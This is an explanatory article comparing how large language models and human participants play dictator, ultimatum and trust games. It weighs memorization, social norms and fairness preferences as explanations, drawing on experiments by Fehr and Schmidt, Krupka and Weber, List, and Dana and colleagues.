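# Why Language Models Play Fair in Economic Games: Memorized Results, Learned Norms or Genuine Preferences

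## The games and three explanations of a fair offer

Economic games are short experiments in which the participants' choices determine how much money each of them takes home. Economists have used them since the early 1980s to measure how far people depart from pure self-interest. In the past few years, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked to divide a sum of money with a stranger, many of these models offer half.

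There are three possible explanations for the model's fair offer. The model may be disposed to care how the stranger fares. It may be repeating what it has read about the experiment, since many textbooks and websites describe these games. Or it may be choosing the split that people generally regard as decent. All three explanations predict a fair offer in the standard experiment, but their predictions differ once something in it changes.

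### The rules, and how people play

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was about 28% of the sum. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann reran the analysis in 2014 and found it robust except in its handling of games where the dictator may also take money from the other player.

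The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, because it is better than nothing, so a selfish proposer who foresees this would offer the smallest amount possible. People play quite differently. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Mean offers varied considerably between studies (26% in one small study in Peru, 51% in one in Japan), and the participants were mostly students, typically dividing about $10.

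An ultimatum offer can come from a preference for fairness or from fear that the responder will reject a low offer. The dictator game removes the second motive, so it is stronger evidence of what a player cares about. The drop from an average offer of 40% in the ultimatum game to 28% in the dictator game roughly indicates how much of an ultimatum offer comes from fear of rejection, though the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

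In the trust game, a sender passes any part of an initial sum to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. In the example in Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), both players start with $10, so if the sender passes on everything, the receiver can keep $40. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender sends nothing. Yet in the original 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, 30 of 32 senders sent money, $5.16 on average. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders sent about 50% of their money and receivers returned about 37% of the tripled sum, and these figures are now a common benchmark for language models. At those rates, a sender gets back roughly $1.11 for each dollar sent.

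### How a language model plays

A model plays by responding to a text prompt. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, July 2025) includes the full wording of its prompts. The system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, reads "You are a helpful assistant." A one-line greeting follows, and then the rules: the model is paired with another player and must decide how to divide $100, and the other player simply receives whatever the model gives. The prompt includes an example in which the dictator keeps $60 and gives $40. The model must put one amount inside double square brackets so that a program can find it.

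For any prompt, a model produces probabilities for what text comes next, and software draws an answer from them, with a setting called temperature controlling how much the draws vary. Because answers can differ between runs, researchers run the same prompt many times, starting fresh each time. Wang and colleagues continued until they had 100 valid answers, discarding refusals and answers in the wrong format. In earlier experiments, some models had replied that an AI cannot accept payment. The 100 answers show how one model's output varies and are not equivalent to answers from 100 participants. Seemingly minor changes to the prompt can also affect the answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts, choices shifted significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons across four models and several games.

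Nobody pays the model, and usually no second person receives anything. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical money from their averages, so anyone who compares a model's offer with the human average of 40% is comparing unpaid play with paid play.

It also matters which kind of model is playing. Developers first train a network to predict text, which produces a base model that continues whatever passage it receives. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, which produces a post-trained model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) draws the same distinction and warns that recent base models may have learned partly from text that other models wrote, so even a base model may not reflect human writing alone. By default, a post-trained model takes on the character of a helpful, polite assistant.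 Most published game results come from post-trained models, so the dictator in them is normally this assistant character.

### Three explanations and a fourth possibility

A **memorized result** is a published finding or textbook answer that a model has learned and reproduces as its choice. On this explanation, the model gives half because text about such games links them with even splits, and its choice depends on how closely the prompt resembles that text. But the average human dictator gives 28%, so a model reciting the average should give $28. The explanation therefore requires that the model learned some other part of the literature, perhaps popular accounts of the ultimatum game, in which people typically offer an even split.

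A model can follow a **learned norm** without having read about the experiment. A social norm is a shared view of which actions are appropriate in a kind of situation, and a model can learn many norms from ordinary writing about splitting bills or sharing cake. A model that follows such a norm gives half because half is appropriate, whatever it wants for the recipient. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes human dictators who give less than an equal share as bearing a psychological burden, which depends on how far they fall short and how strongly they are inclined to follow rules. The same paper notes that researchers regard the dictator game as a pure measure of prosociality. So even when humans play, a fair offer could reflect either a norm or concern for the recipient.

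An **other-regarding preference** is a disposition to choose for the sake of what others receive, even when the chooser gets less as a result. A model with this preference gives $50 so that the recipient will have it. The definition covers only what the choice depends on, not whether the model feels anything.

The fourth possibility is that the model is not responding to the situation at all. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) altered the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received a guaranteed 40 points. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, still accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points. The payoffs had no visible effect on its choices, though its acceptance rate alone would have made it look easy-going.

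Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found in *Benevolent Dictators?* that DeepSeek-V3, a larger Chinese model, stayed close to an even split across nearly all their dictator prompts. Wang and colleagues tested the same version and found that it put half its money into a shared project. They also found that it mostly opened 50 of 100 boxes in a game where one box hides a bomb and there is no other player to treat fairly. A habit of answering "half" would explain all three results, but this is only a suspicion, because opening 50 boxes also maximizes expected winnings.

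These explanations can combine. A model might recognize the dictator game and then apply the norm associated with that game in its training text. Post-training might turn a norm into something that behaves like a preference. If a model gives $50 under the standard wording but $35 under an unfamiliar one, part of its generosity may come from recall and the rest from something else.

### What each explanation predicts

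In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 runs of Wang and colleagues' $100 dictator game. The model could have been reciting the even split from memory or following a norm of equal shares, the obvious norm for a windfall between strangers. A preference for equal outcomes or a habit of naming the midpoint could also have produced $50. More runs of the same prompt would not show which explanation is correct.

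Testing the model in a second role only partly helps to separate the explanations. As an ultimatum responder, GPT-4o set its minimum acceptable offer at $1, again in every run. People often reject offers that low, so the model was not reproducing human results in both roles. But $1 is the textbook answer for a selfish responder, and a responder who cares about the proposer would also accept it, since rejection leaves both with nothing.

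The explanations predict different behavior when the game changes. The table shows what each explanation, on its own, predicts for a model that initially gives $50.

| Change to the game | Memorized result | Learned norm | Other-regarding preference | No response to the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Story:** new setting and labels, same payoffs | The even split fades if the model no longer recognizes the game | $50 if the new setting also calls for equal shares; otherwise the gift moves | $50, since everyone receives the same as before | $50, or a shift that follows irrelevant wording |
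| **Payoffs:** each dollar given becomes $3 for the recipient | $50 | $25 if the norm is equal outcomes; $50 if it is "hand over half" | $25 for a player who wants equality; up to $100 for one who wants the largest total | $50 |
| **Recipient:** someone who has no use for money | $50 | $50, unless the norm makes an exception | Close to $0 | $50 |
| **Approved action:** everyone involved considers it proper to keep the whole sum | $50 | $0 | About $50, since the recipient gains as much as before | $50 |

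A gift of $25 makes the two payoffs equal. A dictator who gives *x* dollars keeps 100 − *x* and the recipient gets 3*x*, so at *x* = 25 each has $75. A norm of equal outcomes and a preference for equal outcomes therefore both predict a $25 gift. A model's move to $25 rules out rote repetition but doesn't show whether the model is following a norm or acting on a preference.

The test in the last row separates norm from preference most clearly, but developers train the assistant to follow instructions, and a sentence about what everyone considers proper can work as an instruction. Changing the recipient doesn't fully separate the two either, because people approve of giving more to the needy, so the norm also changes with the recipient's need.

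There is already evidence on the first row. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Dong, Kunievsky and Evans wrote many descriptions of each of seven decision tasks, including the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, without changing the payoffs. They reported that a pattern fitted to a model's choices under some descriptions often predicted its choices poorly under another. A stable preference over who gets what should have carried over from one description to another, so the result counts against that explanation. It is compatible with all the other explanations, so it does little to decide between them.

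### How widely models differ

It is only roughly true that language models offer half. In 2025, Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models on ten neutral wordings of a $10 dictator game. Most centred on an even split, but Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away more than half, while Qwen 2.5 7B leaned towards keeping more. Gemini was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin". This difference is hard to explain by concern for what the recipient gets, because both names refer to the same currency.

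In August 2026, Bin Tareaf tested twelve small models, whose average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 20% to 60% of the sum. Only one model's average was within five percentage points of the human average of 40%. An offer of 60% fits neither the human average nor a norm of splitting the sum equally.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the money, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Scores on an index of trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Human senders in trust games send about half their money. In games where each player can gain by betraying the other, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

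Cooperation also changed widely between successive models from the same company. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes the models' shared strategic skill to the text they learned from, and their differences in cooperation to each company's later training. The study can't establish this because it compares finished models without varying their training. Still, the changes are hard to explain by memorization alone, because GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano were presumably trained on much the same published experiments.

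## Caring about outcomes and following a norm

A person who gives half in the dictator game may care about the recipient or may be following a norm. Economists have written each motive as a formula, so we can work out when the two lead to the same gift or to different ones.

A person with an other-regarding preference ranks outcomes, meaning who ends up with what, while a person who complies with a norm ranks actions. Two actions can produce the same outcome without being equally proper. For example, it is polite to cut your cake in two and hand over half, but impolite to take half of a cake that is already on someone else's plate, even though each person ends up with half a cake either way. Economists sometimes speak of a "preference" for complying with norms, but wanting to act properly is different from wanting the recipient to have money.

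### Disliking unequal payoffs

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others, whether they are behind or ahead. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the first player's utility is

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α is the loss from each dollar of being behind and β the loss from each dollar of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β lies between 0 and 1. They thought a β of 1 very implausible, because someone with that value would be willing to throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead.

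Now take a dictator with $10 who gives *g* dollars, up to half. The dictator keeps 10 − *g*, the recipient gets *g*, and the gap between them is 10 − 2*g*. The dictator's utility is therefore

*U* = (10 − *g*) − β(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*

Each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar and closes the gap by two. If β is above one half, closing the gap is worth more than the dollar until the gap disappears at $5. If β is below one half, even the first dollar isn't worth giving. No dictator gives more than $5, because that would mean giving up money to end up with less than the recipient. With a β of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4, giving $2 is worth 4.4 and giving half is worth 5. With a β of 0.25, the same three choices are worth 7.5, 6.5 and 5. So the model predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, unless β is exactly one half, which leaves them indifferent between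 all gifts up to $5.

Many people give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt cite one experiment in which about 60% of dictators did so and another in which about 20% did, and they accept that the data refute the prediction. They account for this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap. Suppose the loss is the square of the gap divided by 16. The dictator then does best by giving $3, because reducing the remaining $4 gap isn't worth another dollar.

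The formula also predicts that more people will give when each dollar given becomes $3 for the recipient. Each dollar then narrows the gap by $4, so giving is worthwhile for anyone with a β above one quarter, until the payoffs are equal.

### Putting a price on acting properly

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), start from the action. The utility of an action *a* is

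*u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ · *N*(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the money the chooser ends up with, *V* is the value of that money to the chooser, and *N*(*a*) is how appropriate people in general consider the action, from −1 to 1. The weight γ is how much the chooser cares about acting appropriately. The recipient's payoff does not appear in the formula. It can matter only indirectly, by changing how appropriate people think the action is.

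This motive can also easily produce an even split. Suppose the norm is "divide equally", so that giving half scores 1 and any other split scores −1, and *V* is the number of dollars. Giving half is then worth 5 + γ and keeping everything is worth 10 − γ, so anyone with a γ above 2.5 gives half.

In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015), the penalty for breaking the norm grows with the distance between the dictator's choice and an equal division. In a $10 game, that distance is always half the gap between the two players' payoffs. For example, a dictator who keeps $8 is $3 away from the norm and $6 ahead of the recipient. Any penalty on the distance can therefore be rewritten as a penalty on the gap, so no amount of data from the standard dictator game could show whether a person is following a norm or cares about unequal payoffs.

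Another problem with explaining choices by norms is that it is easy to name a suitable norm after seeing what people did. Krupka and Weber dealt with this by measuring *N* separately, using people who never played the game. They had 199 participants at three American universities read about a dictator's options and rate each one on a four-step scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end they drew one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session.

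The bonus gives raters a reason to set their own opinions aside and guess what the others will say. If raters share a view of what is proper, that view is the obvious one to coordinate on. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral middle option because raters might have chosen it just to match each other. The ratings don't seem to depend on whose interests are at stake. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) got stable results from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties. Researchers have since asked language models similar rating questions.

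### The same payoffs from a different starting point

Krupka and Weber then compared two versions of the game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the other, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The dictator chooses among the same eleven final divisions in both versions, so they are payoff-equivalent. Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on final payoffs, so it predicts that a given person will choose the same final division in both.

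The ratings did differ. The table shows the average rating of each division that leaves the dictator with at least half. It also shows how much each division is worth to a dictator who values money at face value and would pay $2.83 for each rating point, the average weight that Krupka and Weber's estimates imply.

| Final division (dictator, recipient) | Rating, standard game | Rating, equal start | Worth, standard game | Worth, equal start |
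|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 | $7.73 | $7.45 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 | $7.19 | $6.65 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 | $6.75 | $6.10 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 | $6.55 | $5.92 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 | $6.40 | $5.75 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | $7.46 | $7.63 |

Starting with an equal split makes every unequal division look worse, because the dictator has to take money to reach it. The change is largest for divisions between leaving the recipient nothing and leaving half. Giving the recipient $4 looks mildly appropriate, but taking $1 to leave them with the same $4 looks mildly inappropriate. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that with an equal start, more dictators would split the money equally and, among those who left less than half, a larger share would leave nothing.

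To test this, they recruited 106 other students as dictators at the end of large lecture classes. Each took an envelope of dollar bills out of the room, privately moved bills between it and the recipient's envelope, and dropped the recipient's envelope into a box. Recipients ended up with an average of $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the version with an equal start. Excluding the few dictators who left more than $5, the share choosing the equal split was 17% in the standard game and 37% in the equal-start version, while the share leaving between $1 and $4 fell from 46% to 28%. Sixteen dictators in each version left nothing, so the increase in equal splits came almost entirely from the drop in the $1 to $4 group.

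In the table, the middle options are never the best choice for this average dictator, even in the standard game. Krupka and Weber allow for people choosing them by using a statistical model in which people choose better options more often but not always. They estimate from this model that the students would give up $5.66 to take a "very appropriate" action instead of a "very inappropriate" one.

Inertia could explain part of the result, because people tend to leave things as they find them, and a dictator who did nothing in the version with an equal start produced an equal split. But Krupka and Weber also applied their method to data from earlier experiments with other changes to the game. Where dictators could leave with the $10 without the recipient hearing of the game, the estimated price of acting properly was $5.68, almost the same as in their own experiment. In an experiment by John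 List that added an option to take money, it was only $2.67. Krupka and Weber describe the price as fairly constant at around $5, but the $2.67 estimate fits that description much less well than the other two.

The students' choices changed between payoff-equivalent versions of a game, as did those of the language models that Dong and colleagues tested. To show that a model is following a norm, researchers would need to find its choices moving in the direction that separately measured ratings predict. A model that reacts to irrelevant wording would also change its choices, but there would be no reason to expect them to move in that direction.

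### A rule that benefits nobody

If some people give because they care about norms, they should also follow rules that benefit no one else. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov designed a task to test this. A participant starts with €8, loses €0.08 every second, and moves a stick figure across a screen past five red traffic lights. Each light turns green after five seconds, but the figure can walk on before that. The instructions read, "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." Waiting at all five lights costs €2 and helps no one, so anyone who cares only about payoffs, whether their own or other people's, should walk straight through.

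Of the participants who read that sentence, 62.5% waited the full time at every light. When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov removed the sentence and described only how the lights worked, 12.5% did. People waited more because of the stated rule than out of a habit of stopping at red lights.

Waiting times also predicted giving, though weakly. Sixty-seven of the participants went on to play as dictators with €16, and the correlation between time waited and amount given was 0.19, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.061). The most patient tenth gave nearly twice as much as the least patient tenth, but each of these groups contained only seven people. The correlation may be weak partly because the task can't distinguish among the majority who obeyed completely. In a later version, participants put virtual balls into one of two buckets, and the rule was to use the bucket that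 paid half as much. Rule-following in this version had a correlation of 0.41 with dictator giving. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, found that people in five countries made similar choices in an abstract task of this kind.

People who wait at the lights seem to be following norms rather than simply being kinder. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had groups of four decide, over ten rounds, how much to pay into a shared fund that benefits every member. Without telling the participants, they put those who had waited longest together and those who had waited least together. By the last round, the groups of long waiters were contributing 64% of their money and the groups of short waiters 29%. In randomly mixed groups, however, an individual's waiting time did not predict their contribution. Kinder people should have contributed more in any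 group, whereas people who follow a norm of "contribute if the others do" would stop once their partners stopped.

Results from the ultimatum game suggest the same thing. The seven responders who had waited longest demanded at least €5 of the €16 on average, and the seven who had waited least demanded €2. Rejecting a low offer leaves the proposer with nothing, so concern for the proposer's payoff can't explain the higher demands, but a norm against accepting unfair offers could.

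People may have waited only because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that description and argue that giving in to such pressure is itself a case of caring about norms.

### Norms that depend on what others do and think

Krupka and Weber's formula treats γ as a fixed feature of a person, but the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that willingness to follow a norm depends on other people. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, she gives four conditions for a social norm to exist. Enough people must believe that a rule exists and applies to this kind of situation (contingency), expect others to follow it (empirical expectations), think that others believe it ought to be followed (normative expectations), and prefer to follow it on condition that these expectations hold (conditional preferences).

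The last condition separates norms from habits. Bicchieri points out that she brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. A norm can also exist without anyone being seen to obey it. Her example is the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They were avoiding situations where a norm of returning favours would apply, which makes sense only if the norm existed.

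People can follow a norm without thinking it through. Bicchieri describes a quick process in which a person notices cues, matches the situation to similar ones in memory and does what is normal there. On this view, starting both players with equal amounts, as Krupka and Weber did, changes behaviour because "taking" reminds people of different situations than "giving" does.

Krupka and Weber's ratings cover only part of this account, because they measure what people believe others approve of but not what people expect others to do. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) measured both, using a simplified traffic-light task with one light. Asked to make assumptions about other people, 28.5% of participants said they would wait if at most a fifth of others followed the rule, and 56% if more than four fifths did. The share who said they would wait also rose, from 35% to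 56%, when more people were assumed to disapprove of rule-breaking. In a version where participants could watch others do the task, 77% waited when there was nobody to watch and 55% when they saw six people walk through without waiting. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that seeing violations leads to more violations.

On Bicchieri's account, then, dictators who share only because of a norm should stop sharing once they learn that most people keep everything, even if most people still approve of sharing. Dictators who share because they care about the recipient would have no obvious reason to stop.

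### When nobody would know

A dictator who learned as a child to share equally, and fully absorbed the lesson, would feel guilty about keeping more than half even if nobody could trace her envelope and everyone else kept all the money. She seems to fall between the two motives, because she gives because of a norm but behaves like someone with a settled concern for other people.

Secrecy removes the fear of criticism and the hope of a good reputation, but a giver may still be acting from guilt or from concern for the recipient. Giving in secret therefore does not show whether she is following a norm or cares about the outcome.

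Bicchieri holds that guilt and shame may strengthen the tendency to follow a social norm but are never the only or ultimate reason for it. A dictator who would share regardless of what others did or thought is following something closer to a moral rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts this with the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory, in which people absorb norms in childhood until they feel a need to obey them. The theory implies that people who have internalized a norm should follow it whether or not they expect others to. According to the entry, the evidence doesn't support Parsons's theory as a general theory of social norms, though it may describe moral norms.

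Some people obey a rule unconditionally, at least when the rule is to wait at a traffic light. In experiments by Gächter and colleagues, between 55% and 70% of participants obeyed when they were alone and anonymous, giving up about half of their possible earnings. Roughly 22% said they would obey however few people disapproved of breaking the rule, and a similar proportion said they would obey however few others did. Concern for others can't explain their obedience, because waiting at the light benefited nobody.

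A more useful way to test whether the imagined dictator cares about the recipient is to change what her gift accomplishes, because her giving could be independent of other people's opinions even if she doesn't care. Suppose the experimenter tells her that the recipient will leave with exactly $5 whatever she does, and that any money she gives will be wasted. A dictator who wants the recipient to have money has no reason to give. Nor does one who dislikes inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, because each wasted dollar narrows the gap by only one dollar, which is never worth it when β is below 1. If she still feels that she must hand over $5, she is attached to the act of sharing. If she happily keeps the $10, the result is less clear, because her norm may make an exception for pointless gifts. Asking separate raters wouldn't settle whether it does, because they could only report whether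 people in general make that exception.

Gächter and colleagues also gave the rule a purpose. In one version, walking through the red light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Obedience rose from 55% to 61%. Concern for the charity's payoff changed the behaviour of only a small minority, although a larger donation might have had a larger effect.

The test cannot distinguish a person who has internalized a norm about outcomes, such as "make sure the other person ends up with as much as you", from one who simply dislikes being ahead and has a β high enough to make giving worthwhile. Both would keep the $10 when their gift would be wasted, and both would ignore whether the game describes them as giving or taking.

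## Experimenter demand, taking options and reluctant giving in human experiments

Dictators who want to keep the whole sum have to come to a laboratory and read a page of instructions, only to do nothing. Robert Kurzban, in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, suggests that participants find this odd and feel an urge to give at least a little, because giving is the only action the game offers. Many economists also question whether gifts in this game show altruism, and they have tested this by changing the setting in ways that shouldn't matter to a dictator who simply wants the recipient to have money.

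Daniel Zizzo's *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (2010) defines these effects as changes in participants' behaviour due to cues about what counts as appropriate. Some are social, as when a participant wants to please the experimenter. Others are purely cognitive. For example, a participant who is only trying to understand the task will notice that every option on the answer sheet is a gift. Zizzo argues that the cues do the most damage when they push participants towards the result the experimenter is looking for.

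### Hiding the gift from the experimenter

If dictators give to look good to the experimenter, they should stop once the experimenter cannot find out what they gave. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (working paper 1991, journal version 1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues ran the game "double-blind", so neither the recipient nor the experimenter could link a gift to a dictator. Dictators privately took the bills they wanted out of a plain envelope and left blank slips of paper behind, so all the envelopes felt alike. A few envelopes had held only blank slips from the start, so an envelope without money did not prove that its dictator had been selfish.

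Many more dictators kept everything under these conditions. Still, about 40% of dictators gave something in a completely anonymous game in *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002), compared with 64% in Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games in general. The Experimental Economics Center's handbook (2006) notes that a few of the double-blind dictators sent considerable sums.

Dictators give less when they have earned the money. Cherry and colleagues had participants earn their stakes by answering test questions, and nearly all the anonymous dictators then kept everything. The recipient needs the money just as much in either case, so a plain wish for the recipient to have it can't explain the difference. A norm that people may keep what they have worked for explains it easily, as does a more complicated preference that gives weight to who deserves the money.

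### Adding an option to take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports four versions of the dictator game that John List ran in 2005 with students at the University of Maryland. In the first, the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. The second added the option of taking $1 from the recipient, and the third allowed taking up to $5. In the fourth, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

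| Version | Dictator's options | Share who gave | Median transfer | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | Give $0 to $5 | 71% (17 of 24) | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Small taking option | Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% (16 of 46) | $0.00 | $0.33 |
| Large taking option | Give or take up to $5 | 10% (5 of 50) | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Large taking option, earned money | Give or take up to $5 | 6% (3 of 47) | $0.00 | −$1.00 |

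On Fehr and Schmidt's account of inequality aversion, the share of givers should have stayed the same. A dictator who would rather give $2.50 than nothing, because it leaves both players with $7.50, has no reason to switch when she can also take $1, since taking would widen the gap. Only dictators who were giving nothing anyway should have used the new option. Instead, adding the option cut the share of givers in half, even though many dictators didn't use it.

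List thinks that adding the option to take changed the norm. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but once they can also take, it becomes a moderate choice that they can make without looking or feeling greedy. Krupka and Weber's ratings fit this reading, though they implied that dictators in List's game would give up unusually little money to act properly. Dictators might also infer from the taking option that they are entitled to the recipient's money. That would explain why 66% of them neither gave nor took when both sides had earned their money.

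Nicholas Bardsley had independently found much the same thing in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. In *Dictator game giving* (2008), he concludes that gifts do not reveal a concern for others that exists apart from the setting, and may be an artefact of how experimenters present the game. List draws a milder conclusion, stressing that not all dictators chose the most selfish allocation even with the large taking option. Neither a purely selfish player nor the inequality-averse player in Fehr and Schmidt's model would stop at taking $4.50 when $5 was available.

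Later experiments also found fewer givers when dictators could take money. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, cite a 2013 replication in which the share of givers fell from 74% to 34%. In their own experiment with Czech students, it fell from 64% to 42%, a drop just short of conventional significance (p = 0.057). They also asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. On average, dictators thought recipients expected to receive about €1 when only giving was possible, and to lose about €0.70 when taking was also possible.

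Abraham and Krčál suspected that the game is unstable because it resembles nothing in ordinary life, so they let some recipients choose whether to enter it, as people choose whether to ask for help. In this opt-in version, adding a taking option lowered the share of givers only from 50% to 43%. They suggest that the opt-in game measures altruism more reliably, but the evidence is thin. The drop was not significantly different from the one in the ordinary game, and the average transfer fell more in the opt-in game (about €2) than in the ordinary one (€1.50).

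### Paying to leave the game

Some people cross the street to avoid a beggar they would have given money to. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether dictators would do something similar. Each dictator first decided how to divide $10 with a recipient who had not yet heard about the game. The experimenters then let the dictator take $9 and leave instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to divide.

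Dictators who care only about the two players' payoffs should not accept $9 to leave. A selfish dictator would do better to stay and keep $10, and one who cares about the recipient would do better to stay, keep $9 and give away $1. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where β measures how much a player dislikes being ahead, leaving is worth 9 − 9β and keeping $9 while giving $1 is worth 9 − 8β, which is higher whenever β is above zero. Yet across two studies 20 of 61 dictators left, including 17 of the 43 who had decided to give something.

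To test why dictators paid to leave the game, Dana and colleagues ran a private version in which recipients would never hear of it, whether or not the dictator left. Any gift reached them as an unexplained addition to their pay for another task. Only one of 24 dictators paid to leave. Because the offer to leave was the same in both versions, the difference could not be due to obedience to the experimenter or dislike of having the choice, but it could be due to what the recipient would know.

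Dana and colleagues sketch a formula for this motive. If *X* is the sum to divide, *m* the gift and μ the gift that the dictator thinks the recipient expects, the dictator's utility is

*U* = *X* − *m* − *a* · |μ − *m*|

where *a* is how much she minds departing from the expectation. Suppose she thinks the recipient expects $5. If *a* is above 1, she gives $5 and is left with a utility of 5. If she leaves, the recipient expects nothing and her utility is 9. If *a* lies between 0.2 and 1, she would give nothing, but she still does better by paying a dollar to leave. Three of the 18 dictators who had planned to keep everything did exactly that.

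The formula explains the other givers less well. Anyone who gives more than $1 only to meet an expectation should take the $9, but 26 of the 43 givers stayed and gave. Some may have felt committed to a choice they had already written down. In the private version, 13 of 24 dictators still gave something, and the average gift of $1.79 was not significantly below the $2.67 in the ordinary version run alongside it. Koch and Normann (2005) found no difference in giving between a standard double-blind game and one whose recipients did not know they were in an experiment. They concluded that the dictators who still give under double-blind conditions are "purely internally motivated". But as with any secret gift, the internal motive could be guilt rather than concern for the recipient.

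### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators a different way to avoid giving. The dictator chose between action A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and action B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see both payoffs, 74% chose B.

In the other condition, a coin toss decided whether to swap the recipient's payoffs. If they were swapped, A paid the recipient $5 and B paid $1. Dictators saw their own payoffs and could reveal the recipient's with one free click, but about half never did. When the payoffs had not been swapped, only 37% of dictators chose B, because everyone who had not clicked chose A.

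A dictator who really prefers two equal payoffs of $5 to a split of $6 and $1 should always want to look. For example, a dictator with a β of 0.4 gets an average utility of 5.3 over the two possible games if she looks and then chooses the better action, but only 4.8 if she stays ignorant and picks A. Dictators who would share if they knew, but prefer not to know, seem to care more about not being the sort of person who knowingly takes the larger share than about equal payoffs.

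Clicking takes a little effort, though, and people may also be more lenient toward a failure to look than toward a deliberate refusal. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both problems by giving each dictator two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payoffs and one that did not. Opening either took the same effort, and the procedure was double-blind. The share choosing B fell from 78% to 22%. The experiment had only 27 dictators, so the exact figures mean little, but the change was in the same direction as in the earlier experiment.

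*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind. Most participants chose to learn the consequences of their decisions, but about 40% avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it. This average drop is far smaller than the one in the original experiment. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically. This difference would be expected if some of those who received it automatically were reluctant givers who would rather not have known.

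### Dictators who did not know they were in an experiment

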